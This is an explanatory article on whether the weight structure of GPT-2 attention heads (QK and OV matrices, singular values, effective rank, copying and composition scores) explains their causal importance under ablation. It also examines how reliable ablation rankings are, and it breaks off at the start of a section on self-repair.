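# Whether the weight structure of attention heads explains their causal importance

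## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to ablate one?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It moves information from some positions in a text to others. For example, when a model completes a sentence with a name that appeared ten words earlier, attention heads have carried that name forward. To find the heads behind a behaviour, researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs) often ablate, or switch off, one head at a time and measure how much the behaviour suffers. They then examine the weights (the numbers that training sets) of the heads with the largest effects, looking for a property that would explain why those heads matter. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has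 12 layers of 12 heads, and the total of 144 is small enough to test every head.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so the vector at each position is a running sum of the original vector and every update so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. The stream itself does no processing, and a layer can influence later layers only through what it adds to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token a more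 probable continuation.

Each layer of GPT-2 has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions.

### The head equation

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them read from the residual stream, and each compresses a vector of 768 numbers to 64. The query matrix W_Q produces a query at the position that is receiving information, and the key matrix W_K produces a key at every position that might supply it. The product of a query and a key is a score for how strongly the receiving position should draw on the other. The softmax turns these scores into positive proportions that sum to one, and exaggerates the differences between them. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become proportions of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The value matrix W_V extracts the content to move, called a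 value, from each supplying position. The head adds up the values in these proportions, and the output matrix W_O expands the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the residual stream.

Write x_j for the residual stream vector at position j, and A_ij for the proportion of attention that position i pays to position j. The head's output at position i is then

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V,

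and the attention comes from

A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j), with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

The sum runs only over positions up to i, because a position in these models cannot attend to later ones. The formula leaves out a constant that divides the scores, some bias terms, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer. Elhage and colleagues show that most of layer normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor that differs from vector to vector.

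The four matrices enter the equation only as two products, the QK matrix and the OV matrix. Doubling every entry of W_V and halving every entry of W_O does not change the head's behaviour, so the size of W_V alone means little. The products are more meaningful to measure because this rescaling leaves them unchanged. Each product is a 768-by-768 matrix, but it can transmit at most 64 independent directions because the two matrices multiplied to form it share a dimension of only 64.

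### Why the QK and OV matrices can be studied separately

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes once it attends there. The OV matrix acts on a given vector in the same way whichever position receives the result. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two matrices separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns frozen. In the small models they studied, which have attention heads but no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Multiplying the matrices together therefore shows how much each attended token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

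Because the QK and OV matrices are separate, a single head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK matrix relates "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV matrix relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and nothing in the head relates all three words at once. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their one-layer models.

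The same division into QK and OV helps with much larger models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examines a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The QK side matches sounds rather than identical words, and the OV side simply copies the line break.

The two matrices are separate, but both act on the same residual stream, which by the later layers contains whatever earlier heads have written. Luger and colleagues traced one puzzling case, in which a head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a", back to an earlier head that had written information about Zambia at the position of the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The QK matrix alone would not have been enough to determine where the head attends in that text, because attention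 also depends on the head's input.

### Singular values and eigenvalues

A matrix with more than half a million entries is too large to read directly, so researchers summarise it, usually with singular values or eigenvalues. A two-by-two example shows how the two differ. Let D be the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), which triples the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the second unchanged. Let M be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0). M also triples the first coordinate, but then swaps the two coordinates, so it turns (1, 0) into (0, 3) and (0, 1) into (1, 0).

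Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, and it maps each one to its own output direction, scaled by some factor. These factors are the singular values. They don't depend on the output directions, so D and M both have singular values 3 and 1.

Eigenvalues belong to the directions that come out along the same line on which they went in, and each eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies such a vector. For D they are again 3 and 1. For M they are about 1.73 and −1.73: the vector (1, 1.73) comes out 1.73 times as long, while (1, −1.73) comes out 1.73 times as long and reversed. (For a matrix that rotates everything, the eigenvalues are complex numbers.)

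The singular values of a head's OV matrix measure how strongly the head transmits its input, regardless of what it turns that input into. The eigenvalues help show whether the head outputs what it received. Elhage and colleagues extend the OV matrix to map input tokens to output logits, then take positive eigenvalues as evidence of copying. They warn that this is not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of its input tokens.

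### Induction and indirect object identification

Much of the research on individual heads concerns two simple behaviours. One is induction, which means continuing a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

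The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" now holds information about "cat". The later head is the induction head itself. Its QK matrix matches the current "cat" with that information, so the head attends to "sat", which its OV matrix then copies. Olsson and colleagues nevertheless define induction heads by their behaviour, because analysing weights is much more complicated in large models with MLPs. Their definition also usefully leaves open whether a given induction head has the expected structure in its weights.

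The other behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A person could do this by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 generated sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

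### Ablation, patching and circuits

Ablating a head means replacing its output while leaving the model's weights unchanged, then running the model and measuring how its behaviour changes. The replacement may be zero, the head's average output, or its output on some other input, and the choice can affect the result. On the IOI task, researchers usually measure the drop in logit difference. A head's causal importance is the size of the change, and it is defined only for a particular behaviour, metric and kind of ablation.

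In the head equation, the heads within a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so removing a head means deleting one term from a sum. Standard software instead joins the 64-number results of all 12 heads into one list and multiplies that list by a single large output matrix, after which every number contains contributions from every head. An ablation therefore has to act before this multiplication. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compares existing code that acted after it with a corrected version, using GPT-2 small. The induction-style prompt consisted of four random words, a full stop, and then the first three words again. The effects of the 144 heads under the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

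Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal values with the value the model computed on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's output with the saved version, and checks whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows which ones change the prediction. Ablating a head by replacing its output with its output on another input is the same operation.

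Patching is more selective than setting a head to zero because it leaves in place whatever the prompts have in common. If both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, a head that handles only those shared features will show no effect. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find, as does the direction of the swap. To test whether a component is enough to restore a behaviour, researchers copy its values from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not. To test whether the behaviour needs that component, they copy the values the other way.

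A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues, who proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the IOI task, left the MLPs intact in their test. Researchers differ on how small the set must be. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, define a circuit as the minimal set that can perform the task, and in practice search for the smallest one that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in much of the literature, researchers claim only that the set is sufficient. Under that looser usage, membership of a circuit does not by itself show that a head is indispensable.

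### The question

An ablation result applies to one behaviour on one set of prompts. It can show that a head matters there but, as Huang points out, not what the head computes. The weights have a much wider scope, because the QK and OV matrices determine how the head would respond to any input. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied for its part in tracking the width of a line of text. The same head also links the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split, and the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776". An ablation on a line-breaking task would measure only the head's part in tracking line width, while a summary of its full weight matrices would blend all of these functions.

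Ablation can show that a head matters, and the head's weights describe what it could do. The question is whether what the head could do explains why removing it harms the model.

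## Which properties of a head's weights are measured?

To explain a head's causal importance from its weights, researchers measure properties such as the size of a matrix or how many directions it uses. Some of these measurements describe the head itself, but others depend on how training divided the head between its four matrices. A different division would change those measurements without changing the head.

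### Only the products describe the head

Doubling a head's W_V and halving its W_O leaves the head's behaviour unchanged but doubles the Frobenius norm of W_V, the usual measure of a matrix's size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Other scaling factors can give W_V any positive norm without changing the model's predictions. The query and key matrices can be rescaled in the same way. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that rescaling a pair also makes one matrix's gradient larger and the other's smaller, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

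Rescaling is only the simplest case. As *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) shows, one can replace W_V with S⁻¹W_V and W_O with W_O S, where S is any invertible matrix of the head's inner size (64 by 64 in GPT-2 small):

(W_O S)(S⁻¹W_V) = W_O W_V.

A suitable S makes all 64 singular values of W_V equal without changing what the head does. A few dominant directions in W_V alone therefore show how training factored the OV matrix into W_V and W_O, but they don't establish anything about the head. Every change of this kind preserves the products W_OV and W_QK, the set of directions that W_V reads from, and the set that W_O writes to.

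In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) counts this freedom for queries and keys. A head with an inner size of D has D² redundant dimensions. In GPT-2 small, that is 4,096 of the 98,304 dimensions of a head's query and key weights, or about 4%. Even this small share makes the norm and singular values of each separate matrix arbitrary.

The two products are not quite the whole head, because GPT-2 also adds a bias vector to every query, key and value. The query bias gives some tokens a higher attention score whichever position is attending. The value bias adds one fixed vector to the head's output wherever the head attends. Neither appears in the QK or OV matrix. (The key bias has no effect, because it raises all of a position's scores equally and the softmax cancels it.)

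### Layer normalisation and rotary position encoding

Layer normalisation rescales each vector and multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain, so scale can also be moved between the gains and the head's weights. If one doubles everything that layer normalisation passes to the head and halves W_Q, W_K and W_V, the head behaves as before, but its OV matrix is half as large and its QK matrix a quarter as large. Even these products are therefore well defined only after the researcher has folded the gains into the weights. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, report that preprocessing the weights of GPT-2 small in this way substantially changes a common measure of the connection between heads, so a study should state whether it folded in the gains.

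Each vector is still rescaled after folding, which limits comparisons of norms in two ways. First, doubling the embeddings and every layer's output would double every OV matrix but leave the predictions essentially unchanged, so an OV norm is meaningful only relative to other norms in the same model. Second, an output of a given length matters less when it joins a larger residual stream. Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes paths through different layers hard to compare. The same applies to norms, so comparing two heads in one layer is safer than comparing a head in layer 2 with a head in layer 10.

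Rotary position encoding causes a different problem, and only for the QK matrix. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, where the QK matrix handles it like any other content. Models such as Llama and Mistral instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score, before scaling, becomes

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(j−i) W_K x_j,

where R_(j−i) is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The head now has a different QK matrix for each distance. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) accordingly treats rotary attention as a special case of a mechanism with a separate score matrix for every pair of positions. The plain product W_QᵀW_K is the matrix for distance zero, which describes a position attending to itself. Its singular values still belong to the head, but two heads that share this product can attend quite differently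 at other distances.

Rotary encoding also removes most of the freedom to redistribute weight between queries and keys, because a change of basis must be compatible with the position rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that this restricts the permitted rotations to separate two-dimensional planes, and Morrow finds that the redundant dimensions per head fall from D² to D. Simple rescaling is still possible, so the norms of W_Q and W_K remain arbitrary. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the OV matrix, because position enters only through the attention scores.

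Llama 3 and Mistral also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Each head still has its own OV product, but the heads in a group read from the same directions, so they are partly alike by construction.

### Frobenius norm, top ratio and effective rank

The simplest measures use only the singular values, labelled σ₁, σ₂ and so on in decreasing order. A QK or OV matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 nonzero singular values. The table shows the measures for a small matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1.

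| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | √(Σ σ_k²) | 4.69 |
| Top ratio | σ₁ / σ₂ | 2 |
| Effective rank, direct | exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), with p_k = σ_k / Σσ | 3.36 |
| Effective rank, squared | the same, with p_k = σ_k² / Σσ² | 2.28 |
| Participation ratio | (Σ σ_k²)² / Σ σ_k⁴ | 1.77 |

The Frobenius norm of an OV matrix measures the root-mean-square length the head's output would have if its inputs pointed equally often in every direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the vectors inside transformers heavily favour some directions, and the norm does not reflect this. A head may have a large norm because it strongly amplifies a direction that hardly ever appears in the residual stream.

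The top ratio measures how large the largest singular value is relative to the second largest. It depends only on these two values, so it doesn't reflect differences among the rest. For example, a matrix with singular values 4, 4, 0.1 and 0.1 has a top ratio of 1, the same as a matrix with four equal values, even though only two of its directions are strong.

Effective rank uses all of a matrix's singular values. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) first divides each singular value by the sum of all of them. For 4, 2, 1 and 1, this gives the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy of these proportions, which measures how evenly they are spread, is 1.21. The effective rank is the exponential of this entropy, 3.36. Four equal singular values would give 4, and a single non-zero value would give 1. The effective rank never exceeds the ordinary rank, and multiplying the matrix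 by a constant does not change it.

Many researchers square the singular values before dividing. Mechanistic Validity's *B02 — Effective Rank*, a page from an undated online collection of tests for claims about circuits, does this for the QK and OV matrices of every head. The proportions in the example become 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, and the effective rank falls to 2.28. Both versions are legitimate, but researchers have to say which one they use, because the choice can change which of two heads has the higher effective rank. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and thirty of 1 has an effective rank of 22.5 by the direct method and 3.8 by the squared method, while a matrix with five equal singular values has an effective rank of 5 by both.

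The participation ratio is a similar count that gives even more weight to the largest values. None of these counts depends on the overall size of the values, so a head whose output is negligible can have the same effective rank as one whose output dominates its layer. Mechanistic Validity cautions that a low-rank head may be irrelevant and a high-rank head critical. Determining whether effective rank still tends to correlate with importance requires a comparison across all heads.

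### The copying score

The matrices D and M from the previous section have the same singular values, so every number in the table is the same for both, even though only M swaps the coordinates. If the coordinates stood for two tokens, D would raise the logit of the token it received, and M would raise the logit of the other one.

Eigenvalues do separate them. The usual summary adds up their real parts and divides by the sum of their magnitudes:

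copying score = Σ Re(λ_k) / Σ |λ_k|.

The score ranges from −1 to 1. D scores (3 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 1, and M scores (1.73 − 1.73) / (1.73 + 1.73) = 0.

Researchers calculate this score for a head on the expanded OV matrix W_U W_OV W_E, where W_E turns a token into its initial vector and W_U is the unembedding. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, but its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O, so the calculation takes little compute. The numerator, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, equals the sum of the expanded matrix's diagonal entries, each of which is the effect of a token on its own logit.

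A random matrix has, on average, as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so an untrained head should score about 0. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in the eigenvalues of their models' OV matrices before training. After training, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were significantly copying by the eigenvalue test, which agreed with what they saw when they inspected the expanded weights by hand. They used the same test on QK matrices to detect matching, where a token attends to other copies of itself.

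The score can still mislead. The matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its copying score is a perfect 1. Yet its first diagonal entry is −1, which means that the first token lowers its own logit. The score describes copying on average over all tokens, and a behaviour may depend on just a few of them. It is also blind to size, like effective rank. And it assumes that the head receives raw token embeddings, which is less and less true in later layers. (The copy scores that Wang and colleagues report for the IOI heads are a different measure, which counts how often a name is among the tokens that the head promotes most.)

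It is unclear what should count as copying. In models slightly larger than the ones they analysed, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than the tokens themselves.

### Singular vectors and token directions

Singular values give the strength of each direction but not its content. For the content, researchers look at the directions themselves. The singular value decomposition writes the OV matrix as a sum,

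W_OV = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ,

in which each term detects an input direction v_k and responds by writing an output direction u_k with strength σ_k. Multiplying u_k by the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the highest scores all belong to, say, first names, the researcher concludes that this part of the head deals with names. Yamagiwa and colleagues credit this way of reading singular vectors to a 2022 post by Beren Millidge and Sid Black. Mechanistic Validity's *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition* treats alignment between a head's top OV direction and the tokens of a task as evidence that the head's weights encode the claimed operation.

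Reversing the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves the matrix unchanged, so a singular vector with names at one end of its list could belong to a head that promotes names or to one that suppresses them. Only the sign of the input along v_k determines which it does. The difference matters in the IOI task because the model has to promote one name over another.

Long vectors are a second source of error, because a token with a long unembedding vector gets a large score on almost any direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small these vectors tend to belong to tokens the model rarely predicts. They subtract the average unembedding vector and rescale every token's vector to the same length before comparing. They also replace the one singular vector with the whole 64-dimensional space that a head reads from or writes to, and look for the tokens closest to it.

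A direction that matches no tokens may still be important. An early head's output often serves as input to a later head, and this intermediate signal need not resemble a token.

### The composition score

One further measure concerns the link between two heads. Induction heads depend on such a link, and Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for how strongly a later head reads what an earlier one writes. Write W for the earlier head's OV matrix and W′ for a matrix of the later head. The composition score is

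‖W′W‖ / (‖W′‖ ‖W‖),

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. For the effect on the later head's keys, W′ is its QK matrix. For the effect on its queries, W′ is the transpose of the QK matrix, and for the effect on its values, W′ is its OV matrix.

Yamagiwa and colleagues expand the score in singular vectors and show that its square is a weighted average of the squared cosines between each direction the earlier head writes and each direction the later head reads. The weights come from the squared singular values, so the strongest directions count most. The score lies between 0 and 1, but even a meaningful value can look small. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/768, so two unrelated heads in GPT-2 small should score about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtract a random baseline of this kind.

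The formula is easy to get wrong. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues reported that the induction heads in a two-layer model drew on just one first-layer head. They later found that a bug in their software had reordered the matrices in the product to save time, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. The corrected scores confirmed the original link and showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

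Yamagiwa and colleagues object more generally that a few strong directions can dominate the composition score, even if the two heads otherwise have little in common. Their alternative, the projection kernel, gives equal weight to all 64 directions that a head writes or reads. It sums the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces, so it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for complete overlap. In a two-layer model, it picked out both expected pairs of previous-token and induction heads and almost nothing else. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs and relatively high for many others.

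The composition score and the projection kernel agree closely across the 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop is a statistical artefact, because selecting pairs that are extreme on either measure weakens the correlation between them. But researchers usually report the strongest connections, and the two measures give very different lists of those. Yamagiwa and colleagues prefer the projection kernel partly because its top connections more often join heads with known roles in the IOI task. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from one task, and connections between other heads may serve other behaviours. The projection kernel also has the opposite weakness to the composition score, because it counts a barely used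 direction as much as a dominant one.

### Weights, attention patterns and activations

Researchers also call some properties "structural" that can be measured only by running the model on text. One is the share of a head's attention that goes to the previous token. Another is the entropy of its attention, which is low when the head concentrates on one position. Elhage and colleagues use a value-weighted attention pattern, which multiplies each attention proportion by the length of the value vector at that position. This corrects for heads that attend to an unimportant token but move almost nothing from it.

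The QK matrix is easy to confuse with the "attention matrix". *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (Hayase, Collins and Karakida, 2025) studies the singular values of the attention matrix, which is the grid of proportions A_ij for one input, with a row and a column for every position in the text. These singular values change from text to text, unlike those of the QK matrix.

The distinction affects how surprising a correlation with importance would be. If a researcher measures a head's attention on the IOI prompts and then ablates the head on the same prompts, both results reflect what the head did on those prompts. A correlation between them may be informative, but it does not show that the head's importance could be predicted from its weights.

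### Spectra before and after training

A head's spectrum, the full list of its singular values, is hard to interpret without knowing what random weights would produce. Training starts from random weights, and the squared singular values of a large random matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which confines them to a single hump with sharp lower and upper edges. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) confirmed this for a small network without attention heads, and found that most of the singular values still followed a slightly modified version of the law after training. A value far above the upper edge therefore suggests structure learned in training.

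The law needs a correction for attention heads. A QK matrix starts as the product of two random matrices, so its spectrum is wider than the law for a single matrix predicts. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a personal blog post that its author marks as a work in progress, simulates random products with GPT-2's dimensions to obtain the right baseline. Without this baseline, the upper tail of an untrained head's spectrum could be mistaken for learned structure. The baseline is also far from low-rank, with an expected participation ratio of about 55 out of a possible 64 for random matrices of this shape.

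According to the post, most QK matrices in trained GPT-2 small stay close to that baseline. In a typical head, the largest squared singular value is only about four times the smallest, so the strongest direction is roughly twice as strong as the weakest. The exceptions are mainly in the earliest layers, where some heads have one or two directions much stronger than the rest. Heads within the same layer also differ widely. In larger models, including the bigger members of the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters), each head's strength is concentrated in fewer directions.

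These nearly flat spectra weaken the case for interpreting singular vectors one at a time. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two directions gives an equally valid decomposition, and when they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the directions by a large angle. So in most GPT-2 QK matrices, many individual directions are poorly determined, and only the space they span together is stable. The post does not cover OV matrices.

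Studies of larger models mostly examine the weight matrices of a whole layer, without multiplying them together or dividing them by head. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) finds, in three language models, that query matrices depart further from the random law than attention-output matrices do. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 models and finds that, in most of them, the query matrices have the most departures. Its threshold seems too low, though, because it classes an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values in each LLaMA-2-7B query matrix as outliers, which is more than a third of them. The spectra in both papers also depend on how training divided each product between two matrices. They are evidence that training changed the weights, but they don't describe any particular head.

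The measured properties clearly vary with depth in all of this work. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues find that the norm of the QK matrix is large in the first layer and falls with depth, while the norm of the OV matrix gradually rises. In the blog post, the largest singular value of the QK matrix also falls through the first part of the network and then levels off. (The post puts the turning point at about layer 18, which cannot be right for a model with 12 layers.) Dewage and colleagues report that the share of squared strength in their outliers also declines from early to late layers. Heads in the late layers of GPT-2 small therefore tend to have larger OV norms and smaller QK norms than the average head, whatever their function.

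## How reliable is a ranking of heads by ablation?

An explanation of a head's importance from its weights can be no more reliable than the measurement of that importance. Researchers usually measure importance by ablating heads and ranking them by the size of the effect. A head's rank depends partly on what replaces its output, the metric, and how later layers respond to the change.

### What the replacement leaves in place

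Zero and mean ablation can rank the same heads differently. Suppose the right answer is "Mary" on half of the prompts and "John" on the other half. Head A adds 3 to the logits of both names on every prompt, and head B adds 2 to the logit of the right name only. A researcher ranks the heads by how much ablating each one lowers the right name's logit. Zero ablation lowers it by 3 for A and by 2 for B, so A ranks first. Mean ablation of A has no effect, because A's output is the same on every prompt. B's average output adds 1 to each name, so mean ablation of B lowers the right name's logit by 1, and B ranks first.

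Both rankings are valid, because zero ablation removes everything a head adds, while mean ablation removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. In the example, A makes the model more likely to produce some name, and B picks out the right one. The ranking also depends on the metric. If the researcher had measured the difference between the two names' logits, A would have had no effect under either method.

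Zero ablation removes a head's value bias, which is not part of the OV matrix, while mean ablation leaves it in place. If a head ranks high under zero ablation mainly because of its bias, no property of its OV matrix can explain the ranking.

Some heads seem to have nearly constant output. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) examined a small transformer trained to continue numerical sequences. Mean ablation of its first-layer heads raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that their output hardly depends on the input. Zero ablation could still have done serious damage if later layers relied on the constant. However, mean ablation may understate the differences between heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, used zero ablation because the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished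 one group of heads from another.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen prompt. The head really produces this output, but it may contain misleading information. If head B's output on a "Mary" prompt is replaced with its output on a "John" prompt, it adds 2 to the wrong name's logit, and the logit difference falls by 4 instead of 2. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing, and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information that the head normally provides. In their extreme case, a model relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of one half, but if it receives the component's value for the other input, it becomes certain of the wrong answer.

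Li and Janson propose optimal ablation to reduce spoofing. They replace the head's output with the constant, found by gradient descent, that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. If the search succeeds, the effect can't exceed that of zero, mean or resample ablation, because zero and the mean are themselves constants, and resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random, which on average can't do better than the best one.

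The comparison of these methods covered all 144 heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. It also included counterfactual ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on a copy of the prompt that uses different names. This avoids much of the spoofing because the rest of the sentence still matches, but it only works for tasks where such a copy is easy to write.

| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
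|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | Its average over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Its value on another prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | Its value on the same prompt with new names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the effect of zero ablation was about nine times that of optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. That follows from their definition of importance, which includes only information about the particular prompt, so head A in the example above would have no importance. Optimal and counterfactual ablation had similar effects for the median component, but their average effects across components were 0.0035 and 0.0296, so the two methods must differ greatly for a minority of components.

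The rank correlation of 0.590 between zero and counterfactual ablation is more worrying for anyone who wants to explain a ranking. Many components change rank when the researcher switches methods, so a weight property that correlates with one ranking may not correlate with the other.

### Huang's test of a full ranking

Huang checked a zero-ablation ranking of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small more thoroughly than most such rankings are checked. The study began with the coding error described earlier, a misplaced hook (the piece of code that intervenes while the model runs). The head effects measured with the misplaced hook were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057). The same comparison in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads, gave r = 0.001, and again the two top-five lists had no head in common. The error is easy to miss because the faulty code runs without an error message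 and does change the model's predictions.

For the correct ablation, Huang generated 200 copying prompts in the repeated-word format introduced earlier, and used half of them to select the five heads with the largest effects. The largest of 144 noisy measurements are likely to be overestimates, so Huang measured those five heads again on the other half, the held-out set.

GPT-2 small gave the right word on 99.5% of the prompts. Ablating a head could therefore make the model much less confident without changing its accuracy, so Huang measured the logarithm of the right word's probability instead. The ranking was very stable by this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the prompts. This rules out the particular choice of prompts as the source of the ranking, but not a systematic error. A misplaced hook, for example, would presumably also give a stable ranking,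 because it would cause the same error on both halves.

On the held-out prompts, ablating one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which means the right word lost about a third of its probability. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose effects averaged 0.029. Another 1,000 sets replaced each selected head with an unselected head from the same layer, and these averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets matched the selected heads. (Controls from the same layer are just as necessary for weight measurements, many of which vary with depth.)

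It is less clear whether the five heads matter for copying in particular. Huang also ablated them on addition problems, which lowered the log-probability of the right answer by about 0.27, roughly two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the two effects was 0.139, and a difference that large was uncommon but not rare among random sets of heads (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The difference shrank to 0.056, well within the range of random sets (p = 0.274).

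Addition is an odd control, because GPT-2 small did not solve a single problem. The effect there is a change in the probability of an answer that was already very unlikely under the model. In DistilGPT2, which also failed every addition problem, the selected heads did affect copying much more than addition (p = 0.001). So the evidence against specificity is limited to one model and one control task, but GPT-2 small also provides no good evidence for specificity.

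The locations of the five heads add to the doubt. Three are in layer 0, one is in layer 1, and one is in layer 11, the last layer. A head in layer 0 receives only the tokens and their positions, so it can't perform the matching step of induction, which depends on information from an earlier head. The prompts also all have the same layout, with the answer four tokens before the final word, so a head might help by attending to a fixed position. Huang does not claim that the five heads compute induction. They may well supply general information that most later computation depends on, whatever the task.

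Zero ablation makes this harder to settle, and Huang lists the lack of a comparison with mean or resample ablation as a limitation. If the early heads mainly add something constant, mean ablation could move them far down the ranking. Even if they stay at the top, a property related to copying may be the wrong thing to look for in their weights.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a similar result for whole circuits. Circuits made of entire heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples of a task, and ablating them did more harm than ablating random sets of the same size. But ablating one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. The overlap between circuits came largely from shared MLP blocks, so this is weaker evidence about attention heads than Huang's result. Still, it suggests that comparing a component with random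 ones is too easy a test of whether it has a specific role.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because later components may compensate for the loss. Researchers detect this by comparing the head's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the head's output contributes to the correct token's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the head and let the later layers respond. Without compensation, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a head should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

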